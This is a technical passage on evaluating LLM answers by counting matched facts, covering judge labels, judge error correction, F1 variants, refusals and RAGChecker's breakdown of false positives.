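When one text states a fact more precisely than the other, entailment runs only one way. "Born on 14 March 1879" entails "born in 1879", but not the reverse. If the answer is vaguer than the reference, a whole-text check gives full precision and no recall for that fact. If the answer is more precise, its fact counts as a false positive even if the date is right, while the reference's fact still counts as stated. Such differences are common in real text. Jiang and colleagues found that most of the conflicts in a dataset of supposedly conflicting web pages were outdated facts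 or small discrepancies, such as "January 25, 1994" against "1994".

List matching has no direction, so one decision counts for both the answer and the reference. This is simpler, but the prompt has to specify how much vagueness to accept, or the judge will be inconsistent. The whole-text check is the better default for prose, while list matching suits answers that are lists, where each item has one natural counterpart.

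### Two labels or three

The simplest label is yes or no. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (Tamhane, Addanki et al., 2026) describes a method built at Adobe for testing agents that analyse data. It pairs facts one to one and gives no partial credit, so that the scores stay easy to interpret. A matched fact is correct, an unmatched one is wrong, and the report can list every added and omitted fact word for word.

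Some judges may also answer "partly supported". In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), the judge lists which of the reference's claims the answer covers and which it misses, then labels the whole answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. A partial label is most useful for whole answers. A single fact that is only partly supported usually contains more than one piece of information, and splitting it again is better than giving it a middle label. Otherwise the evaluator has to decide how much credit to give for partial support. Suppose the reference supports six of an answer's ten facts, partly supports two and doesn't support the other two. Precision is 0.8 if partial support counts as support, 0.6 if it doesn't, and 0.7 with half credit.

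Another set of three labels separates facts that conflict with the reference from facts that are absent from it. Jiang and colleagues use these labels in a different part of their system, where the judge decides whether a web page supports a claim, contradicts it or takes no stance. A page contradicts a claim if it gives a different value for the same thing, such as Merry Clayton as the singer on a track when the claim has Patti LaBelle. If the page supports the rest of the claim but lacks its date or figure, the label is "no stance". Their two-label prompt for scoring summaries would put both cases under "not supported".

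Reducing these three labels to two hides how an answer went wrong. Giordano and Razniewski report all three for each model. Llama 4 Scout had almost the same precision on organisations (53.0%) as on scientific concepts (52.7%), but the sources contradicted 14.1% of its facts about organisations and 23.7% of its facts about scientific concepts. Two labels would show the similar precision but not the difference in contradicted facts.

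The third label, "contradicted", is also useful for recall. When a model gave a person's birth date as 11 May 1986 and the reference had 11 May 1989, the judge marked the reference's fact as contradicted, which shows that the model got the date wrong rather than leaving it out. In the earlier example of Einstein's birthplace, Spain and Germany would both be labelled "contradicted", which shows that the false positive and the false negative come from a single mistake. With only two labels, they would look like an invented fact and an unrelated omission.

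Even the middle label, "neutral", can have two meanings. Giordano and Razniewski tell their judge to use it when the evidence conflicts, so it covers both conflicting evidence and evidence that doesn't address the claim. It is best to record all three labels and merge them only when calculating scores, because nobody can recover the third label after merging.

### Small classifiers and prompted models

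The labels supported, contradicted and unsupported correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral in natural language inference. Researchers trained small classifiers for this task before they could prompt large language models to do it. *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods. It turns an answer into triplets, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and labels each triplet against a reference. It doesn't check what the answer leaves out, so it doesn't measure recall.

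Triplets have clear boundaries, which helped. Checking triplets scored about ten points higher than checking the response all at once, when one contradicted triplet was enough to mark the whole response as contradicted. But triplets also lose information. The triplet (Trump, president of, US) has no place for a date, though it was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

People labelled 11,000 triplets from seven models' answers, and the judges then labelled the same ones. Macro-F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

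| Judge | Type | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, best version | Language model with a small classifier trained on its internal states | 81.3% | 60.8 |
| AlignScore | Small classifier | 78.9% | 59.5 |
| RoBERTa-NLI | Small classifier | 76.6% | 55.9 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted model | 74.8% | 59.8 |
| Claude 2 | Prompted model | 52.0% | 36.6 |

AlignScore, which has about 356 million parameters and can run on an evaluator's own computer, was more accurate than GPT-4 but had no lead on macro-F1. GPT-4 did better as the checker in a complete system. On questions that models had answered from memory, the share of unsupported and contradicted triplets correlated with the human figure at 0.84 when Claude 2 extracted the triplets and GPT-4 checked them, and at 0.76 when a fine-tuned Mistral extracted them and AlignScore checked them. Some of that difference may come from the extraction.

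Small classifiers can also process only a short text at a time, so Hu, Ru and colleagues had to cut long references into pieces of around 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If a fact needs support from two pieces, neither piece alone will entail it. A prompted model can process the whole reference and follow rules about rounding or vagueness, which a classifier can't do without new training.

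Claude 2 and the original GPT-4 are long out of date, so the table shouldn't determine anyone's choice today. Recent evaluators often use language models small enough to run locally, which removes much of the cost advantage of classifiers. *JANUS* used Qwen3-8B. Giordano and Razniewski tried seven models and chose Gemma 4 26B because it was among the closest to human labels and cheap to run. A set of 2,000 judgments took them 1 to 1.5 hours.

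Language models can also rely on background knowledge when they should use only the reference. Claude 2 often labelled a triplet as contradicted for this reason when the reference had no information about it. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found a related problem when they asked models to find unsupported information in summaries. Of the 150 missed errors they examined from GPT-4o, 102 were true statements that were absent from the source text. When annotators replaced such statements with false ones, for example by naming a different British city, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the replacements. A judge that makes this mistake when counting facts will accept true additions that the reference doesn't support, and precision will come out too high.

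### How accurate the judges are

To test their matching judge, GPT-4o, Peisakhovsky and colleagues gave people the same lists and instructions, using output from four models on 140 summaries. Judged against the human matches, about 5% of the matches GPT-4o reported were wrong (precision 0.95), and it missed about 8% of the real ones (recall 0.92). But the lists were short. Summaries with errors had fewer than two each on average, so there were fewer items to confuse than in two lists of 20 facts.

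Detecting unsupported information was much harder than matching it. The best of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.67 when it had to find the errors itself. These were 2024 models, and newer ones are probably better, but a judge that is good at matching two finished lists may be worse at checking facts against a text.

Giordano and Razniewski tested the judge on that second task. People gave one of three labels to each of 100 facts on the precision side and 100 on the recall side. The judge chose the same label for 84% on the precision side and 75% on the recall side, or about 80% overall. With 100 facts per side, either side's figure could easily be off by seven or eight points.

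They also ran two controls for precision. When they submitted facts taken from Wikipedia, which was part of the reference collection, the judge accepted 91.5%. When they replaced the object of each fact with one from a fact about another subject, such as giving a person someone else's birthplace, it accepted 2.2%. These swapped facts are nearly always false as well as unsupported, so a judge that relied on its own knowledge would reject them too. A harder control would use facts that are true but absent from the reference.

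When checking recall, the judge sometimes required an almost word-for-word restatement. One model described the Ramal de Braga in Portugal as a railway line and gave its connections, operator and length. The reference called it a branch line, and the judge answered "neutral" because none of the model's facts used that description. Giordano and Razniewski consider this too strict. The label is defensible, since not every railway line is a branch line, but a reader might well think the model had conveyed the point.

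Their figures give an upper limit on the effect of this strictness. The judge labelled 74.9% of reference facts neutral, and 7% of those labels, covering about 5% of all reference facts, came with an explanation that the fact was not explicitly stated. If all of these labels were wrong, average recall would rise from about 19% to about 24%, which is a large change for scores that low. Giordano and Razniewski suggest partial credit for equivalent wording, but a prompt with examples of acceptable paraphrases would keep the labels simpler.

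### How judge errors change the score

Suppose an answer has 25 facts, the reference has 40, and they share 20. A judge that misses a tenth of the true matches finds 18.

| | Correct count | Judge misses a tenth of matches |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 20 | 18 |
| False positives | 5 | 7 |
| False negatives | 20 | 22 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

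In list matching, each missed match counts as two errors, because the same fact is scored as both an addition and an omission. If the judge misses a tenth of the matches, all three scores fall by a tenth of their value. A whole-text check decides each direction separately, so the judge may miss a fact in one direction and catch it in the other. If it misses a tenth in each direction, the scores still fall by a tenth on average.

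Judges also accept facts that they should reject. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for both errors together:

$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Here θ is the true precision, p is the precision the judge reports, q₁ is the share of supported facts it accepts, and q₀ is the share of unsupported facts it rejects. The same formula works for recall, with q₁ and q₀ measured for that direction.

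*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that rejects 10% of correct items and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. If an answer's true precision is 0.80, this judge reports 0.78, but if it is 0.20, the judge reports 0.42. The judge overstates scores below 0.75 and understates scores above it, so good and bad answers look more alike than they are.

If the evaluator knows both error rates, they can solve the formula for the true value:

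$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the reported 0.42, this gives (0.42 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.12/0.6 = 0.20. The correction needs a set of facts that people have labelled. It also enlarges random error in p, here by a factor of about 1.7 (1/0.6), before counting the uncertainty in the error rates. If a judge's q₀ and q₁ add up to 1, it is no better than guessing, and its scores can't be corrected.

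The two errors can also cancel out. At the rates Peisakhovsky and colleagues measured, the example above, with its 20 true matches, would give 18.4 correct matches and about one false one, or 19.4 in total, and precision would be 0.77 instead of 0.80. The total is close, but two or three of the individual decisions would be wrong, which matters to anyone who reads them to find out what the answer got wrong.

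Comparisons between systems are safe only if the judge has the same error rates on each of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when those rates differ, applying one correction to both models can bias the comparison or reverse it. Suppose system A has a true precision of 0.80 and system B has 0.76, but B's wording is closer to the reference. A judge that more readily accepts near-verbatim restatements might miss 10% of A's true matches and only 3% of B's. It would then score A at 0.72 and B at 0.74, ranking the worse system first. Correcting both scores with the average miss rate would still leave B ahead. To rank the systems correctly, the evaluator has to label a sample of facts from each one and correct each score with that system's own error rates.

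## From the judge's lists to precision, recall and F1

Once the judge has decided which facts the two texts share, a few lines of code can calculate the scores, as long as the judge's output is in a form the code can count.

### What the judge should return

Take the earlier example with the reference "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany" and the answer "Einstein was born in Spain in 1879". Suppose the answer's facts are numbered A1 and A2 and the reference's facts R1 and R2. A suitable output would be:

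```json
{
  "matched": [
    {"answer": ["A1"], "reference": ["R1"],
     "reason": "Both give 1879 as the year of birth."}
  ],
  "added": [
    {"answer": "A2", "label": "contradicted",
     "reason": "The reference gives Germany, not Spain."}
  ],
  "missing": [
    {"reference": "R2", "label": "contradicted",
     "reason": "The answer gives Spain as the birthplace."}
  ],
  "overall_verdict": "partly correct"
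}
```

The code counts the distinct A numbers under "matched" and divides by the number of facts in the answer, which gives a precision of 1/2. It then counts the distinct R numbers and divides by the number of facts in the reference, which gives a recall of 1/2. The reasons don't affect the score, but they let a person check a decision without repeating the whole comparison. The overall verdict is optional and the code never reads it, but an evaluator might ask for it to compare with the counts later.

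Evalite, a testing library for AI applications, has a scoring function called *answerCorrectness* that similarly returns separate lists of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Each entry contains a statement and a reason. The function also returns every statement extracted from the two texts, so a user can see whether the judge left any out.

When code does the arithmetic, the same lists always produce the same score. The evaluator can also change the formula later, for example to give recall more weight, without rerunning the judge.

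### When the judge does the arithmetic

Some methods also have the judge calculate the final scores. Bhathena, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, FastRAGEval, in *MM-BizRAG*, a paper about a system that answers questions from business documents. A single prompt tells the judge to split both texts into facts, give each fact a 0 or 1, average each list of scores to get precision and recall, and calculate F1 from them.

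The last two steps add a risk for no benefit. A language model can get an average wrong, especially for a long list, and the mistake is hard to notice because the number looks reasonable. The output also includes the individual 0s and 1s, so an evaluator can recalculate the averages from those instead of using the judge's.

The single call is worth keeping because it costs about half as much as RAGChecker, an earlier method that needs two calls, and agrees better with human grades. Two annotators graded 200 answers as incorrect, partially correct or completely correct. FastRAGEval's recall had a correlation of 0.808 with their grades, compared with 0.748 for RAGChecker. Bhathena and colleagues calculated three kinds of correlation, and FastRAGEval got 0.808 on all of them. The three are equal when both sets of scores take only two values, so the sample may have contained few partially correct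 answers, where counting facts should matter most.

The prompt also has a loose rule for precision. A fact can score 1 even if it contains more information than the text it is checked against, as long as nothing conflicts. If the reference gives revenue of $40 million, the fact "Revenue was $40 million, mostly from exports" in the answer could pass as a whole, although the reference doesn't mention exports. The experiments mainly used recall, where this matters less.

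In other work, the judge rates precision and recall directly instead of counting facts. *IGMiRAG* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that retrieves documents and writes long explanations from them. The judge summarises what the answer and the reference have in common, then rates the answer's precision and recall from 0 to 100, to two decimal places. The prompt describes five bands for these ratings. For instance, a recall between 60 and 80 means that the answer covers most of the key information and misses only a few minor details. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two ratings.

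These ratings are impressions of the whole answer. If the judge returns a recall of 72.50, it doesn't list the missing facts, so nobody can check the number or find out what to fix. The two ratings also overlap, because the description of middling precision mentions omissions. A missing fact can therefore lower both ratings, whereas in a fact count it lowers only recall.

Ratings like these may still rank systems sensibly, but they should not be compared with scores from counted facts. Even within the paper, "F1" refers to two different measures. The overall F1 of 65.9 for Hou and colleagues' system averages six benchmarks, four scored by word overlap with short reference answers and two by the judge's ratings.

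### A worked case

Tamhane and colleagues, whose Adobe method pairs facts one to one, publish a full example in which a user asks an agent to plan a model that flags credit card accounts at risk of default. The agent has to find the right datasets, choose the input variables and define what counts as a default.

The agent got the general type of model right and chose three correct input variables. But it picked the wrong datasets, and it defined default mainly by how much of their credit a customer was using, while the reference used failed payments over the next 30 days. It also left out a warning that one variable would leak the outcome into the training data. The judge counted about 14 facts in the answer, 12 in the reference and 5 matches:

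$$\text{Precision} = \frac{5}{14} \approx 0.36 \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{5}{12} \approx 0.42$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 5}{14 + 12} \approx 0.38 \qquad \text{Overlap accuracy} = \frac{5}{14 + 12 - 5} = \frac{5}{21} \approx 0.24$$

The paper reports precision, recall and the last figure, which it calls accuracy. This accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct facts across both lists, so unlike ordinary accuracy, it doesn't require true negatives. It equals F1/(2 − F1), so it ranks answers in the same order as F1, but it is lower unless the answer is perfect or has no matches. An accuracy of 0.24 in one paper and an F1 of 0.38 in another can describe the same answer.

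Tamhane and colleagues multiply each score by 9, so precision becomes 3.2, recall 3.8 and accuracy 2.1. The judge also gave the answer 8.5 for tone and 8.0 for clarity on the same scale. The overall score was 5.1, higher than any of the three factual scores, which is a good reason to report the factual scores separately.

The judge's count of about nine added facts is approximate because it depends on how the facts are divided. The added facts named in the paper total eight if the three wrong datasets count as one fact, or ten if they count separately. Precision would be 5/13, or 0.38, with eight added facts and 5/15, or 0.33, with ten. Numbering the facts before matching removes this uncertainty.

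#### References that recalculate themselves

The method is mainly for questions whose answers keep changing, such as "what were last week's audience sizes". A written reference would be out of date within a week, so Tamhane and colleagues write each reference as a Python function that queries the live data when the evaluation runs. The agent and the function use the same data, so a correct agent should match the reference whatever that week's numbers are. If the data system's interface changes, the function fails visibly, whereas an outdated written answer would silently cause correct agents to be marked wrong.

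This also fits well with a fixed list of reference facts, because the function returns named values, so "last week's audience size" can stay on the list while its number changes. But someone has to write and check the code, and if the code leaves out part of the question, every agent that answers that part will lose precision. The credit card example doesn't really test the idea, because its function only retrieved a stored specification.

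Tamhane and colleagues tested whether such references help by comparing the judge's pass or fail labels with those of three experts on 53 cases. They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and −1 for complete disagreement. The paper also gives the precision and recall of the pass or fail labels (not of facts), which can be used to work out how many cases the judge and the experts agreed on.

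| What the judge received | Correlation with experts | Cases in agreement | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference as code | 0.427 | 34 of 53 | about 24,600 |
| Reference as written instructions | 0.331 | 33 of 53 | 29,200 |
| No reference | −0.379 | 17 of 53 | about 70,000 |

The judge needed a reference. Without one, it compared the agent's work only with the agent's own final checks, without using the live data, and it disagreed with the experts more than half the time.

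The advantage of code over written instructions is much less certain. The paper describes it as a 29% improvement in correlation, but this reflects agreement on just one more case out of 53, which could easily be chance. Some advantage is plausible, because the judge sometimes followed the written instructions too elaborately and produced a reference with extra facts.

Agreement was also modest with the code. The judge passed all 25 answers that the experts passed, but also 19 of the 28 that they failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran both the agent and the judge, which may have made the judge lenient. The study compared pass or fail labels, so it doesn't show how accurate the precision and recall figures were.

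### Counting matches from both sides

The usual formulas for precision and recall use the same count of true positives. This works if every match pairs one fact with one fact, as in the Adobe method, but it can give the wrong recall with a whole-text check.

Suppose the reference has four facts:

- R1: Einstein was born in 1879.
- R2: Einstein was born in Germany.
- R3: Einstein was a physicist.
- R4: Einstein won a Nobel Prize.

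The judge extracts two facts from the answer:

- A1: Einstein was a physicist born in Germany in 1879.
- A2: Einstein had two brothers.

The reference supports A1 but not A2, so precision is 1/2. The answer states R1, R2 and R3 but not R4, so recall should be 3/4. But if the code counts true positives in the answer, there is only one, A1. There is also one false negative, R4, and the recall formula gives

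$$\frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{1}{1 + 1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The formula has added a number of answer facts to a number of reference facts, and the two texts divide the same information differently. In general, let $a$ be the number of answer facts that the reference supports, $r$ the number of reference facts that the answer states, and $N$ the number of facts in the reference. Then

$$\text{correct recall} = \frac{r}{N} \qquad \text{mixed recall} = \frac{a}{a + (N - r)}$$

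The mixed and correct recall are equal if $a = r$ or if no reference facts are missing. Otherwise, the mixed recall is too low when the answer combines several reference facts into one, and too high when it splits one reference fact into several. If an answer states only one of four reference facts but splits it into three pieces, its correct recall is 1/4 and its mixed recall is 3/(3 + 3), or 1/2. Repeating a correct fact can also raise the mixed recall without adding any information.

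Ragas's published definitions for its Factual Correctness metric have this problem. True positives are the "number of claims in response that are present in reference", false negatives are claims in the reference that are absent from the response, and recall is TP/(TP + FN). The problem doesn't appear in the documentation's Eiffel Tower example, because each text states the shared fact once.

The fix is to keep two counts of matches:

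$$\text{Precision} = \frac{a}{a + FP} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{r}{r + FN}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the example it is 0.60, compared with 0.50 from the mixed version. The shorter formula, TP/(TP + 0.5(FP + FN)), is reliable only when precision and recall use the same count of matched facts (TP).

This is why each "matched" entry in the output above lists facts from both texts. For this answer, the entry would pair A1 with R1, R2 and R3, and the code would count one match for precision and three for recall. FastRAGEval also avoids the problem by scoring each text's facts in a separate list.

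### How much each kind of mistake costs

Suppose a reference has ten facts and an answer makes one mistake. The answer could add an unsupported fact, leave out a reference fact, or replace a correct fact with a wrong one.

| Mistake | Matched | Added | Missing | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| Omission | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.947 |
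| Substitution | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

An addition or an omission lowers the score by about 0.05. A substitution lowers it by 0.10 because it counts twice, like the wrong birthplace in the Einstein example. *Mesures d'évaluation* (2018), a set of French lecture notes on evaluation, lists this as a drawback of the F-measure because additions and omissions get too little weight compared with substitutions.

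The notes propose the slot error rate instead, which counts every mistake once. It adds up the substitutions, omissions and additions and divides by the number of facts in the reference:

$$\text{Slot error rate} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{omissions} + \text{additions}}{\text{facts in the reference}}$$

All three answers in the table have an error rate of 1/10. Calculating it requires knowing which added fact replaced which missing one. The "contradicted" labels help, but the judge would also need to record the pairs. The rate can also go above 1 if an answer adds a lot of material, which makes it harder to interpret than F1.

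Whether a substitution deserves a double penalty depends on how the score is used. Someone who reads that Einstein was born in Spain has a false belief and lacks the true one, so it seems reasonable to penalize this more than an omission. Some scoring schemes go further and give contradictions an extra penalty. But the double penalty can mislead anyone who uses F1 to count mistakes, because an answer with one wrong date can get the same score as an answer with one omission and one unsupported addition.

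#### Giving recall or precision more weight

The F-beta score lets the evaluator change F1's equal weighting of precision and recall with a number, β:

$$F_\beta = (1 + \beta^2)\,\frac{\text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

According to *F-beta Score*, the documentation of a function for the statistical language R, the score suits a user who considers recall β times as important as precision. When β = 1, it equals F1.

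Take the Eiffel Tower answer, with its precision of 1.0, recall of 0.5 and F1 of 0.67. With β = 2 the score falls to 0.56, and with β = 0.5 it rises to 0.83. The effect on individual facts is larger than the value of β suggests. When both sides have the same number of matches, the formula becomes

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\,TP}{(1 + \beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP}$$

so with β = 2, each missing fact weighs four times as much as each added one.

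A β above 1 makes sense when omissions are dangerous, such as in a summary of safety instructions, and a β below 1 makes sense when readers will trust whatever the answer contains. The evaluator should choose β before seeing the results, because a different value can change which system wins. β applies equally to all facts, so making one missing fact count more than another requires weights on the facts themselves.

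Ragas' *Metrics*, the library's reference page, lists a default β of 1 for both correctness metrics. In Factual Correctness, atomicity and coverage default to "low", so anyone who wants a detailed analysis has to change both settings.

### Empty answers, refusals and broken output

If an answer contains no facts, precision is 0/0, which is undefined. Recall is likewise undefined if the reference contains no facts. The R function described in *fbeta* returns "not a number" by default in such cases and lets the user choose another value.

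If an answer is empty but the question has a proper reference, recall is 0 and F1 should be 0 too. The shorter F1 formula gives this result, but the version based on precision and recall fails because precision is undefined. That version also fails when an answer has facts but none of them match, because precision and recall are both 0 and the formula divides by their sum. The code should set F1 to 0 in both cases.

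Precision is harder to score when a system refuses to answer. Suppose a system answers five of ten questions with a precision of 0.90 each and refuses the other five. Its average precision is 0.90 if the refusals are left out, 0.45 if they count as 0, and 0.95 if they count as 1. Counting them as 1 rewards the system for saying nothing, while counting them as 0 treats a refusal like an answer whose facts are all unsupported. Leaving them out is the most accurate, provided the number of refusals appears next to the average. Otherwise, a system that answers only easy questions will look very reliable.

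The evaluator also needs a rule for written refusals. A judge could extract "The assistant cannot help with this question" as a fact, find no support for it in the reference and count it as a false positive. FastRAGEval's prompt turns any refusal into the single statement "I DON'T KNOW" and treats an empty answer and "no answer found" as equivalent. This works well when the documents don't contain the answer and the reference is also a refusal, because a system that refuses then gets full marks. If the reference contains an answer, a refusal gets a precision of 0 under this rule.

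Broken output from the judge needs separate treatment, and the most dangerous kind looks valid but is incomplete. In the Adobe example, the reference had 12 facts, of which 5 matched and 7 were missing. If the judge left three of the missing facts out of its list, code that only counted the lists would report a recall of 5/9, or 0.56, instead of 5/12, or 0.42.

Simple checks catch this. Every A number should appear under either "matched" or "added", but not both. Every R number should appear under either "matched" or "missing". No number should appear that wasn't in the input. It also helps to keep each fact, label and reason together in one entry. FastRAGEval asks for the facts in one list and their scores in another, so if the second list is one item short, nobody can tell which fact has no score.

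When a check fails, the code should ask the judge again. If the output is still broken after a fixed number of attempts, the code should record the case as a failed evaluation, because a score of 0 would penalise the system under test for the judge's mistake. It should also count the failed cases. Long answers probably break the output more often than short ones, so dropping the failed cases could favour systems that write long, poor answers.

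Automatic workarounds can hide these failures. Ragas has a function that combines several judge outputs by majority vote. If the outputs have different lengths, or a verdict is missing from any of them, the function logs a warning and uses only the first output. The evaluation then continues with a score that appears to come from several votes but comes from only one.

### Blending in text similarity

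The older Ragas metric, Answer Correctness, combines F1 with the semantic similarity of the two texts. Ragas and Evalite use the same default weights:

$$\text{Score} = 0.75 \times F_1 + 0.25 \times \text{similarity}$$

Blending F1 with similarity makes the score harder to interpret. In an example from Ragas, the reference dates the first Super Bowl to "January 15, 1967" and the answer to "Jan 15, 1967". The answer is completely correct but scores 0.95. If the fact count gave it an F1 of 1.0, the similarity must have been about 0.80, and the answer lost 0.05 for its wording.

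The blend can also give credit to wrong answers. In one of Evalite's examples, the question is who invented the telephone, but the test program returns a sentence about Paris for every question. No facts match, so F1 is 0, but the total will be above 0 if the two texts have any measured similarity. More realistically, an answer might copy the reference's wording but change a number or a name. The similarity will usually stay high, even though the changed detail may be the one that matters.

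Blending similarity with F1 can change a ranking. Suppose one answer has an F1 of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70, and another has an F1 of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.90. The first scores higher on facts, but its blended score is 0.775 and the second's is 0.795.

Similarity might help when the judge misses matches because of unusual wording, since it restores some of the lost credit. Fixing the matching prompt is a better solution, because similarity also gives that credit to answers that don't deserve it. Evalite returns the factual score, the similarity score and the blend, so a user can take the factual score alone.

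### Averaging over many answers

An evaluation usually covers hundreds of questions, and there are several ways to combine the results. Suppose there are only two answers. The first is short and accurate, with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2. The second is long and mostly unsupported, with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1.0.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
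| Second answer | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Average of each column | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| F1 calculated from the average precision and recall | | | 0.60 |

Both answers are poor, and the average F1 of 0.33 reflects this. Calculating F1 from the average precision and average recall gives 0.60, because the strengths of one answer offset the weaknesses of the other. Neither answer has a precision and recall of 0.6. F1 calculated this way is never lower than the average F1, and the gap grows when precision and recall vary a lot between answers.

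A reader who puts the precision and recall from a results table into the F1 formula will therefore often get a higher number than the printed F1. The table may still be correct, but the paper should state which method it used.

The third option is to add up the matched, added and missing facts from all the answers and calculate the scores once. This gives long answers more influence. Suppose one answer and its reference have 40 facts each, and 36 match. Another answer and its reference have 4 facts each, and 1 matches. The F1 scores are 0.90 and 0.25, and their average is 0.58. Pooling the counts gives 37 matches out of 44, or an F1 of 0.84, which is close to the long answer's score because that answer has ten times as many facts.

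Pooling works for estimating how many of a system's facts are supported overall. If each question matters equally, as it does to the people asking them, the average F1 is the better summary. Average precision and recall should appear beside it, since an F1 of 0.33 alone can't show whether a system leaves out too many facts or invents too many.

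## What counts as a false positive

Precision drops by the same amount whichever unsupported fact an answer contains. Suppose the question is "When and where was Albert Einstein born?" and the reference is "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany". If an answer gives the right year and any one of the four facts below, its precision is 1/2.

| Other fact in the answer | What the reference has on it | True? | Relevant? | Kind of false positive |
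|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was born in Spain | A conflicting fact | no | yes | Contradicted fact |
| He was born on a train | Nothing | no | yes | Invented fact |
| He was born in Ulm | Nothing | yes | yes | True fact that the reference omits |
| He played the violin | Nothing | yes | no | True but irrelevant fact |

Spain and the train are mistakes in the answer. Ulm is a gap in the reference, which the evaluator should fix. The violin is off topic, and a developer might fix that by telling the model to stick to the question. All four count equally as false positives, so the count doesn't show which fix is needed.

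### Which ones are hallucinations

Calling the number of false positives a "hallucination count" is ambiguous because "hallucination" has two meanings. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the word first meant content with no basis in the model's input and later came to include content that is false in the world. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) called a name in a summary hallucinated if nobody could infer it from the source document, then sorted these names into factual and non-factual ones.

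The train is a hallucination in both senses. Spain probably is too, but when a fact contradicts the reference, the model may have copied it from a document that was wrong, or the reference itself may be wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), an audit of a test on Mexican regulations, found a reference with an outdated tax figure. All four models had given the current figure, and the test had marked them wrong.

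The claims about Ulm and the violin are true, so they aren't hallucinations in the newer sense. The older sense concerns the text that the model worked from, such as a document it was asked to summarise. A model answering a question isn't given the reference answer, so the absence of these claims from the reference doesn't make them hallucinations in that sense either.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) writes the two criteria as rules for labelling a whole answer. Let $R$ be the reference, let $c$ be a fact in the answer, and let $\models$ mean "entails".

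- Under *reference faithfulness*, the answer is hallucinated if it contains any $c$ for which $R \not\models c$.
- Under *factual correctness*, it is hallucinated only if it contains some $c$ for which $R \models \neg c$, or some specific $c$ that is false.

The rules differ on how to score a correct answer that adds something true. To find out how often this matters, Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness. They then gave the same answers to several judges, first with a faithfulness prompt and then with a correctness prompt.

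People considered 499 of the answers correct. GPT-5.4 labelled 381 of those as hallucinated with the faithfulness prompt, but only 76 with the correctness prompt. However, it also missed more bad answers with the correctness prompt, 47 out of 401 instead of 4. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording and wrongly flagged 84 correct answers with the faithfulness prompt and 54 with the correctness prompt. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge model will apply a loosely worded prompt in the intended way.

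True additions explain much of the problem, but not all of it. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from answers they had judged with the faithfulness prompt, the share of correct answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A fact count also penalizes a true addition less than these labels do, because the addition counts against the answer as only one fact and the answer keeps credit for the others.

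### How RAGChecker divides false positives

Many systems write their answers from documents they retrieve, so an evaluator can check facts against those documents as well as the reference. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the retrieved documents to work out, in four steps, where each false positive came from.

1. The system under test retrieves passages for the question (20 passages of 300 tokens each in the main experiments) and writes an answer.
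2. A judge, Llama 3 70B, extracts the facts from both texts and runs a whole-text check in each direction to get precision and recall.
3. The judge checks each reference fact against each passage. A passage that supports at least one reference fact is relevant, and all the others are irrelevant.
4. The judge checks the answer's facts against the passages. If the reference doesn't support a fact but a relevant passage does, the fact is *relevant noise*. If an irrelevant passage supports it, it is *irrelevant noise*. If no passage does, it is a *hallucination*.

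Ru and colleagues divide the number in each group by the total number of facts in the answer. They define two further measures with the same denominator:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\text{answer facts that some retrieved passage supports}}{\text{all answer facts}}$$

$$\text{Self-knowledge} = \frac{\text{answer facts that the reference supports but no passage does}}{\text{all answer facts}}$$

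Faithfulness does not depend on the reference, so an answer that copies an irrelevant passage can score 100%. Self-knowledge measures how much of the correct material the model supplied from memory. Ru and colleagues prefer it low because they want the system to rely on its documents.

Eight systems answered 4,162 questions from ten domains. One combined GPT-4 with BM25, a search method that matches words. Its precision was 61.0%, with 26.2% relevant noise, 4.1% irrelevant noise and 8.7% hallucination, which add up to 100%. Its faithfulness was 87.9% and its self-knowledge 3.4%. These figures are enough to fill in a table classifying all the facts in its answers.

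| | Reference supports it | Reference doesn't support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some passage supports it | 57.6% | 30.3% | 87.9% |
| No passage supports it | 3.4% | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| Total | 61.0% | 39.0% | 100% |

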